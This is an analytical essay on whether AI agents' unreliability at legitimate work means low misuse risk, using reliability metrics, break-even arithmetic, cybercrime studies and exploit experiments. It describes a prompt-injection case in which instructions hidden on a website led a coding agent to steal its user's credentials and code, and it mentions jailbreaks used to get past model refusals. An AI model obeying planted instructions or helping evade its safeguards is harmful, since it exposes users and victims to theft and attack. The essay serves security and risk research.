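# Inferring low misuse risk from AI agents' unreliability at productive work

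## The inference and the measures it depends on

AI agents are AI systems that work through tasks of many steps largely on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies sell them for programming, customer service and office work. They have often disappointed there, and some people take the disappointment as good news about security: an agent that bungles a refund, they reason, is unlikely to be much use to a spy, a fraudster or a terrorist. Written out in steps, the inference goes like this:

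1. Agents fail often at legitimate work.
2. Harmful tasks need the same abilities as legitimate work, and need them to the same standard.
3. So agents will fail often at harmful tasks too, and the risk from their misuse is low.

Step 1 rests on productivity evidence, meaning findings on how well AI does legitimate work or speeds it up. People argue from three kinds of it. The first is trials that find people work more slowly with AI tools than without them. The best known, reported by Fortune, was run with experienced programmers by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The second is adoption figures, such as those in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These count the businesses that use AI at all, and a slow rise can seem to show that the tools aren't very useful. The third is statistics on finished output. For example, *Writing Code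 vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how far the code that programmers write with AI turns into finished software.

Step 1 will stop holding as agents improve, but the dispute is over step 2. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, in effect relied on step 2 after the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude for cyberattacks. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that he refused to believe attackers get things out of these models that nobody else can. Lee Klarich, an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes the opposite view in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Firms have to learn how to manage unreliable agents, but Klarich says attackers will not have the same learning curve because they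 are already experts at exploiting software.

Those are practitioners' opinions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give reasons to doubt step 2 in general. Attackers exploit a system's flaws, while ordinary workers use it as designed. A study of ordinary users also reports an average improvement, but security depends on the worst case, which is the most a determined bad actor can get out of the model. The paper establishes that the average improvement and the worst case are different quantities but, as a position paper, doesn't measure how much they differ.

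Step 2 also makes two claims, that misuse takes "the same abilities" as productive work and that it must meet "the same standard" of reliability. Finding a bug to fix it plausibly takes the same abilities as finding one to exploit it, but that doesn't show that the agent has to succeed equally often for each use to be worthwhile. Someone can therefore accept the first claim and reject the second, and much of the argument about agents and misuse depends on this distinction.

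### Agents, misuse and uplift

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little to no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and that the outcomes of its intermediate steps are uncertain. This argument applies the oversight condition loosely, so a system that somebody steers now and then still counts as an agent. Many firms keep a person watching, and the hackers in Anthropic's case had to supply human input at points, according to TechRadar.

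A deployer is a person or firm that uses an agent for legitimate work and bears the consequences of its mistakes. An attacker is a person or group that uses an agent to cause harm or to profit from harm.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an agent to cause harm, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues call malicious use. It excludes accidents, even severe ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who run their own agents, where the main concern so far is hacking, and attackers who hijack other people's agents. In one hijacking it describes, attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's coding agent Antigravity read them and stole its user's credentials and code. The inference from unreliability to low risk only makes sense for attackers who run their own agents. Hijacking exploits an agent's poor judgement, so a less reliable agent increases the risk.

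Of these words, "uplift" is used least consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it similarly, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model, which does not involve human performance.

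The sense that bears on misuse is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they have, such as a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues write it as a ratio:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

If speed is the measure, U is below 1 for a programmer who takes longer with an agent than without one. For a novice who could never have done the task alone, the denominator is zero, so any success makes U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny. The same agent can produce both results, which makes it hard to infer danger from a productivity trial. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a sound estimate of the effect on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question".

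The ratio also has a weakness, which helps the case of people who find unreliability reassuring. Raising the chance of success from zero to 2% gives an infinite U, while raising it from 20% to 60% gives a U of 3, even though the second change may well be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and estimating the probability requires knowing how often the assisted attempt works.

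### One success or every success

Single-attempt reliability, p, is the chance that an agent completes a given task correctly on one try. Engineers use "reliability" more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also consider whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are. They keep all of this separate from capability, since a weaker system can be dependable within its limits while a very capable one is unreliable. An agent that often fails may therefore lack the ability to do the task, or have the ability but use it inconsistently. An average success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, which have quite different implications for someone who is free to try again.

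Two measures deal with repeated tries. The older is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and gave the usual way to estimate it. Their model, Codex, wrote short Python functions for 164 problems, and a function counted as correct if it passed a set of automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each and 70.2% with 100 tries each.

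*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the counterpart, pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries at a task succeed. The paper tested customer service agents that change flight bookings or handle returns for a simulated customer while following company policy. In coding, tests can pick out one correct program among many wrong ones, so it makes sense to measure whether any try succeeds. An airline, however, needs the agent to get the booking right for every customer. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

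Both measures come out of the same record. Suppose an agent makes n tries at a task and c of them succeed. Let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, counted as zero when b is larger than a. Then the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The denominator in both formulas, C(n, k), counts the possible groups of k tries from the record. In the formula for pass@k, C(n−c, k) counts the groups with only failures, and subtracting their share from 1 gives the share with at least one success. In the formula for pass^k, C(c, k) counts the groups with only successes. For a benchmark with many tasks, researchers calculate the figure for each task and average the results.

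Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 tries. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Of the 120 ways to pick three, only one contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.8%. From the same ten tries, a security researcher could truthfully call the agent dangerous because it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and a manager could call it unusable because it has less than a 1% chance of getting through three cases in a row.

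| k | pass@k, from 3 successes in 10 | pass^k, from 3 successes in 10 | pass@k if p is exactly 30% | pass^k if p is exactly 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 6.7% | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 92% | 0% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 94% | under 0.01% |

The right-hand columns treat the observed 30% as the true p and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this shortcut for pass^k. Its example agent succeeds 70% of the time, which gives a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%. The shortcut is biased, as Chen and colleagues point out for pass@k. Over many short records, it gives a pass@k that is too low on average and a pass^k that is too high. The counting formulas are right on average but can be wrong for any one record. The bottom row shows 100% only because the record has seven failures,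 so any eight tries must include a success. With only ten tries, three successes are compatible with a true p anywhere from about 11% to 60% at the 95% confidence level.

The gap between the two measures depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. If an agent always succeeds at three tasks out of ten and never at the other seven, its average is again 30%, but pass@k and pass^k are now both 30% for every k, and retrying doesn't help. Real agents lie somewhere in between. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance at every retail task in τ-bench, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight only about 2% of the time. The actual figure was 25%, so it could do some of the tasks nearly always and others seldom. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports both measures from the same three attempts. On one class of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same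 pass@3 and pass^3, which means it got the same result on all three attempts at each task. Anyone who argues from pass@k that a failing agent is dangerous has to show that its failures are random.

Even random failures can be too frequent for retries to help much. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems that Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving on each try. A hundred independent tries would almost certainly solve the second problem but would have only about a 39% chance of solving the third.

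Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds, but someone still has to identify the successful try. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as assuming an oracle that knows which try worked. They compared two ways of choosing among 100 tries by a version of Codex with extra training. The model solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the tests to choose, and 44.5% when they took the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability. An attacker can get the full benefit of pass@k only with a quick, easy way to tell whether an attempt worked, such as these tests. The formulas also assume that each try starts afresh under the same conditions, which is true of a coding exercise but may not be true of a network whose owner has noticed the first break-in.

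Either pass@k or pass^k can be the relevant measure for both attackers and deployers. A programmer with good tests can rely on pass@k because one success in k tries is enough, but a burglar who must get past five alarms in a row needs to succeed every time. For hijacking, each measure can be calculated from the other. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) tests whether agents stick to their security rules when they meet poisoned documents or spoofed identities, and counts a try as a success when the agent keeps every rule. Its pass^k is therefore the chance that the agent holds out k times in a row, and 1 − pass^k is the chance that at least one of k attacks gets through, which is the attacker's pass@k. Across 14 models, attacks succeeded in 41% of the runs in which a simulated user took an active part.

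There are three main positions on step 2. The first is that attackers need working results just as deployers do, so weak results at work are evidence of low danger. The second is that attackers need far less reliability on a single attempt than deployers do, because they "can just try again", as Security Magazine puts it. The third is that the answer depends on the harm, because unreliability protects people from harms that take many dependent steps done correctly over a long time with few chances to start again, but protects them much less from harms that take only one lucky try.

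## The case that weak results at work are evidence of low danger

Sceptics made this case bluntly in November 2025, in reply to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about Chinese state-sponsored hackers. In a Mastodon post, Tentler wanted to see logs and asked why the models obeyed these attackers 90% of the time when "the rest of us have to deal with asskissing, stonewalling and acid trips", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. A University of Melbourne commentary more soberly expressed doubt that the attackers got more reliable work from the tool than other people do.

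Other critics questioned Anthropic's evidence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and reports a complaint from the security expert Kevin Beaumont that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that attackers leave in systems. These are fair objections to one report, but unlike Tentler's question, they don't concern how well agents work.

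His question also treats several different things as the same. Stonewalling is a refusal to help, which developers build into their models on purpose and which an attacker can try to get around. Only the "acid trips", presumably the things a model makes up, are unreliability in the ordinary sense. The 90% comes from Anthropic's claim that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign, which is a share of the work, not a success rate. An agent could do nine-tenths of the work in a campaign where most of the attempted break-ins fail.

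### The shared-errors argument

One can build a much stronger argument from Tentler's question. Attackers use the same models as everyone else, so they run into the same errors. Firms have more money, time and technical support for working around those errors, so if firms still gain little, attackers should gain even less.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) supply the best evidence for these steps in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They treat cybercrime as a collection of small technology start-ups, which face many of the same pressures as legitimate start-ups and some extra ones. Criminals have no major source of outside capital, information spreads poorly among them, and they lose talent to arrests and to the legitimate tech industry. Essentially nobody in the criminal underground can build a leading AI model, so criminals have to adapt mainstream models.

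From 2023, some sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly made for crime. The self-described developers of one such product later admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could do as well or better with a known jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. But jailbreaks for mainstream models became harder to find after late 2024, and those people found usually worked for a week at most. This evidence suggests that the typical cybercriminal gets the same errors as other users and has to deal with refusals as well.

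Criminals also have good alternatives to AI. Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that already circulate on criminal forums. An agent that usually produces broken code gives these users uplift only if it is more useful than a script that already works. Programming is also a fairly marginal skill in high-volume cybercrime, where success depends more on administration, customers and getting the money out, so even a reliable coding agent might not change that business much.

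Even if firms gain little from AI agents, attackers don't necessarily gain even less, because an agent that slows down experienced programmers might still help a novice criminal. The forum evidence mostly goes against this possibility. Users repeatedly reported that AI helped people who could already program, because someone who can't won't know which part of the code broke or how to ask for a repair.

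Marcus Hutchins, the malware researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, reached a similar result by experiment. Scholes (2026) interviewed him for the security company Expel in *AI malware*. When Hutchins acted as a novice, he tended to get malware that "just doesn't work". As an expert, he could perhaps do his usual work a little faster, but the AI gave him no technique he couldn't have found himself. This is one man's account of his own tests, without success rates or a comparison group, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is.

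His result for moderately skilled attackers is more interesting. Language models tend to use the most common way of doing something. That is often what you want in ordinary programming, but security software is most likely to detect malware that uses the most common method. An attacker writing malware may therefore need better work from the model than an employer does, though people usually assume the opposite.

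However, Hutchins thinks the risk was already large before AI, and that AI adds little to it. He points out that attackers were already breaking into networks very easily and had built networks of millions of hijacked machines. He also accepts that AI lets more attackers do more things at less cost, and his colleague Aaron Walton has tracked attackers who used Claude to coordinate work that would once have taken a larger team. Expel updated the article in October 2026 without changing its conclusion that AI makes attacks easier to carry out but doesn't extend what the most capable attackers can do.

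### Whether a large rise in harm would be visible

Sceptics can also argue that these models have been available for years, and that if they made attackers much more effective, somebody should have noticed by now.

Hughes and colleagues make this argument using 97,895 forum threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and matched a list of AI-related words. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found plenty of interest in AI but no credible account of anyone using it to find new vulnerabilities or make meaningfully better malware. They write that they would "expect to see far more evidence" of the gains if these were real.

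Successful criminals might keep quiet, and Hughes and colleagues admit that the more effective users may have less reason to post. They reply that AI was a fashionable subject, that sellers wanted to advertise with it, and that anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable method would have gained status. People on the same forums also discussed at length the criminal businesses that AI did change, such as junk web pages that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. This comparison makes the silence about hacking better evidence than silence usually is.

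However, the study covers only the criminal underground that meets on forums, and leaves out serious organised crime and states. Tentler was doubting a report about a state-sponsored group, so evidence from the forums can't settle that dispute.

Google's security researchers, who watch a wider range of attackers, have seen more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. Another report from the group describes criminals with a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believes that the criminals developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it on a mass scale, and that Google's discovery of it may have prevented this. If so, the attackers made a real gain that never became visible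 harm. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major developments, so Google's account also calls for some caution.

The general figures for cybercrime don't help the sceptics much either, because they have gone up. Bengio and colleagues cite several for 2024 and 2025, including a 23% increase in attempts to steal credentials and a 92.7% increase in the volume of data taken by ten major ransomware families. They think AI's contribution to these trends is limited and probably secondary to other causes. They also note that an apparent increase in attacks can come from better detection, and that AI's exact effect on the number of attacks is unknown. So a sceptic has to show that harm hasn't risen by more than other causes would explain, which is much harder than showing that it hasn't risen at all.

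The argument is even weaker for rare disasters. An attack with a 5% chance of happening each year has about an 86% chance of not happening in three years. We should therefore expect three years without an attack whether the annual risk is 5% or close to zero.

In a sequel to the forum study, Hughes and colleagues added data up to July 2026 and found that criminals had begun to adopt Claude for programming on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate industry. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it, a problem that is also common among legitimate developers.

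This resemblance supports the shared-errors argument, since criminals seem to meet the same obstacles as firms at about the same time. But the reassurance lasts only while results at work stay weak. If criminal results follow legitimate ones, anyone who treats weak results at work as evidence of low danger should also treat strong results as evidence of more danger.

### The official version

Bengio and colleagues made a version of this argument in February 2026. They wrote that autonomous attacks remain limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage ...". The systems issue irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of the operation, and fail to recover from simple errors unless a person steps in. At that time, nobody had reported a real attack that an AI system carried out entirely by itself.

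They describe a similar weakness in legitimate work. Agents could make slides from web searches but couldn't yet handle more complex jobs, such as planning and booking a trip, and they failed more often as tasks got longer. This is probably the best evidence that failures at work carry over to attacks, because agents fail in the same way at both. Results on short or easy tasks can hide this weakness. For example, one AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

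Bengio and colleagues claim only that unreliability limits attacks carried out without human help. They say that attackers and researchers mostly work with the AI, setting the strategy, splitting the operation into manageable pieces and stepping in when the system gets stuck. Unreliability then makes more work for the attacker, which limits how many attacks one person can run but doesn't make each attack harmless. They also say that defenders find it hard to adopt AI tools where reliability is essential, while attackers "face no such constraints".

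Their judgement about long sequences is also dated. Agents have since got considerably further in cyber ranges, the simulated networks where researchers test attacks.

### What "AI as Normal Technology" argues

People who expect AI to change the world slowly often rely on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay seems like a natural source for the argument that unreliable agents pose little misuse risk, since it contains most of the premises.

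Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between capability and reliability has been a major barrier to useful agents. Closing it takes practice in the real world, where errors can have serious consequences. A game-playing program can become superhuman within hours by practising against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of practice had to be safe enough to allow on the road.

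They also argue that new technology spreads slowly because people and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around it.

The third part of the case is that a system has to perform reliably on less critical decisions before an organisation lets it make consequential ones. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to argue against the fear that an AI system will follow its instructions too literally and cause a catastrophe. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, the organisation would stop using it long before putting it in charge of anything important. Elsewhere they say that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

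Narayanan and Kapoor use none of this in their argument about misuse. They argue that the main defences have to be outside the model, because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Their example is an attacker who wants a persuasive email to trick a company's employee. The same email could be ordinary marketing, and only the attacker knows how it fits into the larger plan. They therefore rely on email filters, protections in browsers and operating systems, and staff training. The example works only if the model writes a good email. If they thought unreliability protected people from phishing, they would need the filters much less.

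They are similarly careful about other kinds of misuse. They call the risk of bioweapons real and expect terrorists to find some use for language models, but they consider this no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They would defend against it by restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment. They also complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, which suggests they don't think productivity evidence has settled the matter. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they are expanding the framework into a book.

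The adoption filter depends on the deployer's incentives, which criminals mostly don't share. A firm tests an agent before trusting it because the agent's mistakes can bring the firm lawsuits, lost customers or a revoked licence. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think was a big part of why it fell behind its competitor Waymo. When a criminal uses an agent, most of the damage falls on the victims, and causing it may be the whole purpose. An attacker also doesn't wait for an organisation to grant the agent access to anything important, since getting that access without permission is usually the point of the attack.

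*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that reliability problems give attackers an advantage in cyber operations because attackers "face less downside from failures", especially if they don't mind collateral damage.

Attackers have less to lose than businesses do when an AI agent fails, but they can still lose money and time. One forum user in the study by Hughes and colleagues hesitated to launch an attack made with AI because they were unsure how often it would work. Attackers therefore face part of the same filter as businesses, because they have to believe that the agent is worth using, even though they don't have to show anyone that it's safe.

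### The facts this view needs

None of these writers states the whole inference from failure at work to low misuse risk. Tentler disputes one report, Hutchins thinks that AI adds little, Hughes and colleagues describe one part of the criminal world, and Bengio and colleagues discuss attacks without human help. To get from their points to the conclusion that the risk from misuse is low, these claims have to be true:

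1. Attackers have no models or methods much better than those available to firms. This looks right for the criminals on the forums. It's less certain for states, which Hutchins suspects already have specialised models of their own.
2. Productivity evidence measures the abilities that attackers need, so that an agent which slows down a programmer is also little help to someone looking for a way into a network.
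3. Unreliability holds back attacks that a person steers, as well as autonomous ones.
4. If attackers were gaining much from AI, the people who monitor them would be able to see it and to tell it apart from other causes.
5. An agent has to succeed about as often for an attacker as for an employer before it's worth using, which is the "same standard" part of step 2.

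## The case that attackers can profit from agents that usually fail

How often an agent has to succeed to be worth using depends largely on how much its user loses when it fails. People who consider unreliable agents dangerous argue that attackers lose very little from failures, so they can make money from an agent that an employer would get rid of.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose someone runs an agent once on a task. The run costs c whether or not it works. With probability p the agent succeeds and its user gains V. Otherwise the user loses L, the damage from a bad result, on top of the cost of the run. The average return from one run is:

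pV − (1 − p)L − c

The run pays if this comes to more than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > L + c, so the run pays when:

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. Suppose a deployer's agent settles insurance claims. Each correctly settled claim is worth 10, each run costs 1, and each mistake costs 100 in repayments, complaints and legal trouble. The deployer needs a success rate above 101/110, or about 92%. An attacker with the same gain and running cost, who loses nothing more when the agent fails, needs only to exceed 1/10, or 10%. An agent that succeeds half the time would cost the deployer 46 per run on average and earn the attacker 4.

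When L is zero, the break-even rate is c/V, so doubling the prize halves the rate. In the table, the cost of a run, c, is always 1.

| Loss from a failure (L) | Prize of 10 | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 92% | 51% | 9.2% |

Models of cybercrime often omit the loss term. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), for example, an attack is profitable only if its benefit, multiplied by the chance of getting past the defence, exceeds its cost. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) accept that language models hallucinate, but argue that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

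Rare failures reduce an attacker's profit only slightly, but frequent ones can eliminate it, because the attacker also pays for failed runs. If each run costs 1 and a success earns 10, a 10% failure rate cuts the expected profit per run from 9 to 8, and a 90% failure rate cuts it to zero. Unreliability does limit attackers, but they can still profit at success rates much lower than those at which a deployer gives up.

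L is usually lower for attackers because their victims bear most of the damage, and no customer, employer or regulator holds their work to a standard.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) illustrates the difference. It tests agents on real flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. An agent that attacks a contract gets credit for its best result and no penalty for failed tries. An agent that repairs one has to block the attack and keep the contract working for ordinary users. The best exploit score was 44%, by GPT-5.5, and the best pass rate for repairs was 21.3%, by Opus 4.7. These scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much easier attacking is. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs are better evidence. They blocked 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs passed, because the rest broke the contract for ordinary users, which an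 attacker has no reason to avoid.

However, attackers can also lose something when they fail. They may be arrested, reveal a valuable exploit, or alert the defender, which leaves them fewer tries. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 10, even an attacker needs a 55% success rate. Deployers sometimes have little to lose. Someone who asks an agent for twenty slogans can ignore nineteen bad ones. The loss from a failure is what matters in the formula, whoever runs the agent, and attackers tend to lose less.

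The formula also compares running the agent with doing nothing, but many attackers already have working tools, such as the ready-made scripts that Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums. If an attacker has to choose between the agent and a script that earns 4 in the same time, the agent has to earn more than 4 on top of its costs, which raises the break-even rate from 10% to 50%. This only applies if the agent takes up the attacker's time. An agent that runs overnight without supervision only has to cover its costs.

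### Cheap checks

To throw away a failed result, you have to know that it failed. Attackers can often find out with almost no effort, for example by trying a stolen password on the account. Checking is often harder for deployers. For example, a legal memo that cites an invented case looks much like one that doesn't, so someone has to read it and look up the cases.

Suppose a reviewer catches every mistake at a cost of r per run. This removes the loss L but raises the cost of each run to c + r, so the break-even success rate becomes (c + r)/V. With a prize of 10, a running cost of 1 and a review cost of 5, the deployer needs a 60% success rate, which is well below the 92% needed without review but still six times what the attacker needs. If review costs 9 or more, the deployer cannot make a profit even if the agent always succeeds.

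Checking an agent's work is easy for some deployers, such as programmers with good automatic tests, and hard for some attackers. Propagandists, for example, can't easily tell whether they changed anyone's mind. Theft from smart contracts is close to the ideal case for an attacker, since the stolen money itself shows that the attack worked.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured what this is worth in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their agents looked for flaws in smart contracts and wrote programs to exploit them, entirely inside simulated copies of a blockchain. An exploit counted if it brought the agent a net gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The agent had an hour, during which it could test its exploit on the copy as often as it liked. A real attacker could do the same, because the contracts' code is public, and the failed tests wouldn't alert anyone.

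In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaws. The numbers fit straight into the formula:

- The whole search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run.
- Two runs produced a working exploit, a success rate of 0.070%.
- The exploits were worth $1,847 each on average, so the break-even rate was 1.22/1,847, or 0.066%.

The agent failed on more than 99.9% of the contracts but still made a profit of $109 per exploit. Most of the failures probably weren't mistakes, since most of the contracts may have had no profitable flaw to find. The reason for a failure doesn't affect the attacker's profit, because a run on a sound contract costs as much as a run in which the agent misses a flaw.

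The margin was very thin. With only two successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.009% to 0.25%, so we can't tell whether a second search would make money. One exploit was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, and neither alone would have covered the search's $3,476 cost. That figure leaves out the researchers' time. They had narrowed 9.4 million contracts to 2,849 with simple filters, such as a minimum of $1,000 in tradable funds.

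Other details suggest the estimate was low. One of the contracts would have yielded nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier. Xiao and colleagues also found that the amount of text a model had to process for each successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Anthropic's models. If the cost per run fell by as much, the break-even rate would drop to about 0.02%, or one success in 5,000 contracts.

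### One target or many

An agent with a 5% chance of success on each try has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92), whether it tries one target 50 times or 50 targets once each.

But the average can also be 5% because 5% of targets have a weakness that the agent can always exploit and the rest have none. Retrying one target then leaves the chance of success at 5%, while trying 50 randomly chosen targets once each still gives a 92% chance of at least one success. Or the attack may have a 5% chance of working on all targets and a 95% chance of working on none, for instance because they all use the same filter. In that case, neither retrying nor trying other targets helps.

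| Source of the failures | 50 tries at one target | One try at each of 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, fresh on every try | 92% | 92% |
| 95% of targets are safe from the agent | 5% | 92% |
| The attack works on all targets or on none | 5% | 5% |

So if an agent that fails against a target keeps failing on retries, that target can be safe while many others are not. A well-defended bank can withstand any number of attempts by an agent that gets into 50,000 of a million home computers. An agent's inability to rob a particular bank therefore doesn't show that it will rob few people this year.

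Lohn (2026) notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that automated attacks by worms or networks of hijacked machines typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they keep using the same technique. AI agents might be inventive enough to make each attempt different, which would make retrying a single target much more useful.

Lohn also calculates how much layers of defence would help. If an attacker has to get past n defences, each of which fails with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is:

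1 − (1 − q^n)^N

Stacking even weak defences quickly increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, an attempt has about a 0.02% chance of success, so an attacker needs about 4,600 attempts on average. Five more defences of the same quality raise the average to about 315,000.

The result depends heavily on the attacker starting afresh each time. Lohn considers attackers who learn from every attempt, so a defence they have beaten once stays beaten. Their expected number of failures is n(1 − q)/q, or about 13 for the same ten defences. This learning favours the attacker unless the defender notices an attempt and repairs the broken defences.

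A high chance of getting in eventually doesn't guarantee a profit, though. In the earlier example, the prize is 10, each try costs 1 and the success rate is 5%. An attacker who stops at the first success, or after 50 failures, gets in 92% of the time but spends about 18 on average to gain about 9. Retrying doesn't change the break-even success rate, which is still 10% per try. So with a pass@50 of 92%, an attacker can probably get in, but a thief who calculates the expected return wouldn't try. A spy might, because a spy may value one particular target far more highly.

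### Spam and scams

Criminals made money from tiny success rates long before they had AI agents. In the best-known measurement, *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email. They added their own machines to the network to relay its instructions, and changed the links in some messages so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. They counted a sale when someone reached the purchase page.

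Over 26 days, the network sent 347,590,389 of these pharmacy messages. About a quarter reached the recipient's mail server, 10,522 led to a visit to the site, and 28 led to a sale, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88. Since the researchers saw only about 1.5% of the network, they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day.

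Kanich and colleagues found that spam doesn't pay at every success rate. Criminals who rented out spam networks charged a little under $80 per million messages, so this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 at the market price. The pharmacy's owners and the spammers probably split the revenue, which leaves roughly $49 per sale for the spammer. A spammer paying the market price would therefore need about one sale per 610,000 messages to break even, and the campaign made sales at about a twentieth of that rate. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending the spam for themselves and so didn't pay the market price. The researchers also thought the margin might be thin enough for new defences to make such campaigns unprofitable.

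Kanich and colleagues also warned against using their sales rate in any other context, and it certainly isn't an estimate of how AI agents perform, since a message that was ignored still worked as designed. But the same arithmetic applies to an attacker whose failures cost almost nothing. It applies to honest businesses too. Kanich and colleagues cite an average response rate of 2.15% for advertising sent by post, and companies still pay to send the roughly 98% of letters that get no response.

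Confidence tricks differ because the scammer has to talk each victim into paying. In the classic advance-fee scam, a stranger offers a share of a West African fortune to anyone who will first send some money. The opening email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply see through the trick before they pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats these people as false positives, targets who take up the scammer's effort and yield nothing. The story is absurd because that puts off almost everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends less time on people who won't pay.

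Herley's condition for attacking everyone is that the share of worthwhile targets exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. G + C is the gain before costs, so this threshold is the same as c/V. If 1% of people are worthwhile targets, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

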